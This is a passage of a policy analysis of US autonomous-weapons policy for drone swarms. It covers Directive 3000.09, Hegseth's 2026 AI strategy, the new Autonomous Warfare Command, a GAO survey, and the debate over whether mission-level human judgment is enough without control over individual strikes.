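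The strategy does not mention human judgment over the use of force or Directive 3000.09. It does not repeal the directive, so the directive's requirements still apply to any weapon that comes out of Swarm Forge. But the strategy's priorities conflict with the directive's. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, although much of the directive's practical effect comes from testing.

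The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The directive is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. But the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive senior review, and it is unclear from the strategy which rule would prevail. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. If the board did waive part of the directive, the department might not have to report this to Congress under the 2026 notification law, which was written for waivers under the directive itself.

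Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. This clause bears on whether a supplier may set stricter limits on autonomous weapons than the department does. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, The Next Web reported that October, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, ordered agencies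 to end contracts with companies that try to restrict the government's use of their AI, with narrow waivers. A supplier can still decline to sell, but it now risks losing its government business if it insists on its own limits.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026 Hegseth also brought the scattered drone programmes under tighter central control. A July memo created a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

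The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing for it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Engineers and front-line units would adapt drones together in short cycles, and more of the decisions and money would move closer to those units.

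This could make weapons better suited to the fighting, but it complicates senior review, whose second round comes before fielding but not before experiments. If a unit tries new targeting software in the field, sends back comments and receives another version the following week, officials may struggle to tell when the experiment ended and fielding began.

The Agincourt memo of 30 November gives the department until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human judgment.

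### The GAO survey

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review that included a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The department had reported 378 uses of AI in all, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the ten projects cannot be taken as representative.

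The survey measured how far the projects followed the department's "responsible AI" tenets, six priorities from a 2021 memo, not whether they complied with Directive 3000.09. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are guidance, not rules, and that some projects were at an early stage.

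The answers about monitoring are still somewhat relevant to the directive, because senior review before fielding requires a monitoring plan. A team that could not say whether monitoring would happen would not be ready for that review. However, the survey does not show that any of the ten projects was a weapon that required it.

GAO also found that the department had too few people to help the teams. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and clarify who does what in its forum on responsible AI. The department agreed, but had made neither change by 22 October.

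## The argument that control over the mission is enough

A person who commands an armed swarm would usually set its mission and leave the individual attacks to the drones. US officials argue that a commander who does this can still exercise the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 calls for. They have made much of this case in Geneva, at United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The main text is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper its delegation submitted that August. The weapons it discusses are missiles, artillery shells and air defences, not swarms, so part of the argument below is a reconstruction:

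1. The law of war and US policy require human judgment about the use of force, not manual control of each weapon. Officials state this outright.
2. A commander who understands the swarm and sets its targets, area, time and limits exercises that judgment. Officials make this claim about autonomous weapons in general, and its extension to swarms is reconstructed.
3. Testing shows that the swarm will keep to those limits. Officials state that weapons must pass such tests. That a swarm can pass them is an unstated assumption.
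4. Nobody therefore needs to approve each strike. The 2018 paper implies this for autonomous weapons, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, states it. He wrote as a former official, whose Pentagon office had rewritten the directive.

### Judgment or control

Many states and campaign groups want a different standard, "meaningful human control". Meier gave the US opening statement at the 2016 talks, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), and shared other delegations' worry that this phrase is subjective. Meier preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people shape a weapon's behaviour throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.

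The 2018 paper distinguishes control from judgment. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they are "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". Automation can also serve a person's intentions better by taking away control. For example, the Air Force has a system that takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed.

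That second example is weaker than it looks. The pilot clearly wants to avoid the ground, but in an attack it is often unclear whether a commander would want to hit a particular vehicle.

The United States argues that the purpose of existing treaties is to protect civilians, and that human control is a means to that purpose rather than an end in itself. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, similarly urged participants in the Geneva talks to focus on outcomes rather than on processes such as human control (CNA 2018).

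Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic think judgment without control is too weak. In their review of the 2023 directive, they argue that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. They also object that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level is or who decides. The 2023 revision deleted several references to control, including one to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official told them the deletions were for technical accuracy, and that people had kept asking how control differed from judgment.

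The US replies that no single level of judgment fits every weapon, type of warfare or even function within a weapon. A gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile needs less human involvement than other weapons. This is a good reason not to set one level for everything, but it does not explain why the department sets no levels at all. The department could, for example, cap how long a swarm may hunt vehicles near a town without new orders. As Tan also notes, the rival standard's "meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate".

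In practice the two standards overlap. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three kinds of control that have emerged from the debate: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment where it operates, and control through interaction between people and the machine during use. Mission-level control supplies the first two. The dispute is mainly about the third, and about what a person has to control. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* calls for human control over individual attacks. If forty drones destroy a tank company, that could count as one attack that the commander ordered or as a dozen attacks that nobody ordered separately. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from the 2016 talks, found it unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack required,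 and the 2023 directive does not settle this either.

The disagreement continued at the Geneva session of March 2026, where more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, or of judgment and control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

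### What the commander decides

The United States says sensors and computers allow people to "set the parameters for when, where, and how force is deployed" without constantly steering the weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard similarly, but adds that people also decide why to use the weapon.

In one of Horowitz's examples of how this could work, a commander authorizes an attack and a pilot fires a missile that finds its own target with computer vision. Nobody can recall the missile after launch, but two people have exercised judgment, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. In a harder case, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into a war zone to shoot down enemy bombers, and remains accountable for what they hit. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight, because ground combat involves so many different situations and targets.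 By the same reasoning, the official argument is stronger for a swarm that hunts warships on the open sea than for one that hunts vehicles in a town.

A swarm also differs from a missile in how long it operates. A missile usually reaches its target within minutes, so the facts its user relied on are probably still true when it hits. If a swarm searches for an hour, those facts may have changed by the time it attacks.

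The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) goes further than the 2018 paper. It proposes that a weapon may lawfully attack targets its operator did not know of when activating it, and sets out conditions:

- The weapon must operate in an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy base, or pick out military targets reliably enough.
- The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That estimate should take account of which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating.
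- The user must take feasible precautions, which may include warnings, monitoring, or a mechanism that deactivates the weapon.

These conditions make the commander's task demanding. Besides setting a boundary on a map, the commander needs to know who lives inside it, how often the drones mistake one kind of vehicle for another, and how many targets they are likely to encounter.

### The tank formation that scatters

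Tan describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm to destroy a formation of enemy tanks twenty minutes after reconnaissance finds it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and argues that such a search could break the link to the commander's original judgment.

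The directive's example of a specific target group is a particular formation of tanks, so at launch the order fits a semi-autonomous weapon. If the tanks then drive apart, they are still the ones the operator selected, but the drones may not be able to distinguish them from other tanks.

Suppose the operator selected twelve tanks. If a surveillance drone has followed each one since the order, the swarm can attack those twelve, and the operator has still chosen the targets. If nobody has tracked them, a tank that drives for ten minutes at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it started, an area of almost 80 square kilometres. If a second enemy unit is in that area, the drones may find twenty tanks of the right model and have no way to tell which twelve the operator meant. A swarm that attacks whatever matches the description is selecting its own targets, which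 makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive.

In an intermediate case, software might estimate a 90 percent chance that a tank came from the original formation. The directive gives no threshold for that probability, and Tan wants the department to clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be.

The swarm's legal class stays the same during flight, however. When deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, the department treats it as autonomous if it is built to operate both autonomously and semi-autonomously. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the drones do when a formation breaks up. The swarm can stay semi-autonomous if the drones return home or ask for new orders, but if they search for similar tanks, it needs senior review unless an official waives it.

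Even a swarm that has passed review may no longer be acting on the commander's judgment. The United States accepts that an attack on authorized targets can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorization and attack, and gives a ceasefire as an example. Another example, arguably, is when the target tanks move from an empty wood into a village. The commander weighed the risk to civilians in the wood and may never have considered the village. The directive requires a weapon to stop or seek new input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, but that rule does not stop the attack if the village lies inside the area.

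The best official reply is that a competent commander would foresee this and either draw the area to exclude the village or order the drones to break off if the tanks approached houses. That would work only for changes that somebody foresaw and that the drones can recognise.

Tan also doubts whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if the scattered attack broke the law of war. The official answer is that commanders and operators stay responsible, because machines are not "intervening moral agents". But the United States also holds that a decision must be judged by the information available at the time, and that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. So a commander could be accountable for launching a swarm that destroys the wrong vehicles without having broken the law. The same is true of a mistaken artillery strike, though a swarm could repeat the mistake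 many times before anyone noticed.

### Whether tests can cover a swarm

Officials rely on testing to check that the drones do what the commander orders. The United States repeats the directive's requirement to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour but does not explain how to meet it when many drones interact.

Testers could not try every combination of drone states. If each of 100 drones can be searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact, the swarm has 5^100 possible states, a number with 70 digits. But no test programme for any complex machine covers every case, so it is more useful to ask which limits testers can verify without exhaustive testing.

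Limits on time and area are the easiest to enforce. Each drone can use its own clock and map to block attacks outside the permitted time and area. If every drone stays within these limits, so does the swarm, however the drones interact. The main danger is a fault that affects all the drones at once, such as one caused by false navigation signals.

Limits on total harm are harder to test because they depend on what the drones do together. Each of ten drones might correctly calculate that its own small warhead poses an acceptable risk to the people nearby, even though ten explosions in one street would together pose too great a risk.

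Target recognition is harder still to verify. Suppose a swarm makes 300 independent test attacks without a mistake. That result supports 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a mission with 100 attacks would have a 63 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). In a real swarm, errors are also not independent. The drones run the same software and share what they detect, so the whole swarm could repeat one drone's mistake.

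Testing can therefore support the claim that the swarm will stay inside this area until noon much better than the claim that it will attack only what the commander would have attacked. Testing is still useful, and human gunners make mistakes too.

The United States argues that testing the machine alone is not enough either, citing cases in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. It says such failures often come from operator error and that better training could prevent them.

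Little information about the department's reviews is public. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic cite a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Officials have since declined to discuss particular weapons.

### Treating the software as the weapon

It is also unclear what the department should test. In a swarm, the program that assigns targets may run on a computer far from any drone. CSIS argues that the directive's definition already describes such orchestration software, because the definition depends on what selects and engages targets, not on what flies. But CSIS finds that in practice people still apply the definition to the drone or missile.

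CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands munitions. Such orchestration software would then need its own testing and, unless exempt, its own senior review. This would help with the mixed fleets that Replicator began to buy, where each drone might pass its tests while no one examined the shared program directing the drones.

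The proposal may be too broad. CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that schedules surveillance flights. A narrower rule might cover software only when it picks targets or assigns weapons to them. CSIS also wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

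### The cost of approving every strike

Approving every engagement could take longer than a small drone's battery lasts, and targets move while the drones wait. Suppose 100 drones each find a target at the same moment and one officer spends 20 seconds on each request. The officer would need about 33 minutes to review them all. The average drone would wait about 17 minutes, in which time a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel more than 8 kilometres. Five officers could finish in under 7 minutes, but the swarm would need working radio links to all of them.

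Twenty seconds may also be too little time to judge a target. The Lieber Institute recounts reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about that long on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, and often just endorsed its suggestion. The targets were people and the system was not a swarm, but the case supports the American point that a person can approve a target without exercising real judgment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes similar testimony to a congressional human rights commission in September from Anna Mysyshyn, who researches AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

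Critics of this argument say that if approval has become a formality, the military could improve it instead of removing it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum time for each decision, with waivers for operational commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence.

An officer could also approve targets in groups. If the drones sorted their 100 targets into ten clusters and the officer spent a minute on each, the job would take ten minutes. The officer would have three times as long for each decision and could see how the targets related to one another. This would fit the directive's semi-autonomous category if each cluster were a discrete group.

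An officer could also watch the swarm and stop it when something looked wrong. That takes much less time than approving every strike, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) warns that such supervision is "not a panacea". Supervisors tend to trust the machine too much and may not understand the situation well enough to intervene.

All of these alternatives need a working link to the swarm. The official argument is strongest when an enemy jams that link, because the only choice then is between relying on orders given in advance and not attacking. When the link works and there is time to seek approval, the delay is a drawback, but it does not show that the commander's earlier judgment was good enough.

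### Conflicting official statements

Officials do not describe the policy consistently. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service reports that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, including the kind it calls "human out of the loop". Horowitz says the directive has no human-in-the-loop requirement and that its drafters left the phrase out on purpose.

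Horowitz suggests that people are talking about two different loops: a tactical loop, in which a person approves a particular strike, and an operational loop, in which a person authorizes the mission and sends the forces. The official also told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which fits the operational loop. The statement may be true in that sense, but it is not very informative, because somebody also authorizes the launch of a missile that can't be called back. A member of the public who hears "always in the loop" will probably think that a person approves each strike.

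Horowitz quotes the 2022 US nuclear policy, which explicitly commits the country to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The directive contains no equivalent commitment for swarms.

After President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, talked in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

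A commander who launches a swarm is involved in its attacks, so a rule requiring human involvement allows mission-level control. A rule against autonomy in major military actions might require more, because a swarm that selects its own targets is autonomous under the directive. But an attack by one swarm may not count as a major action. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.
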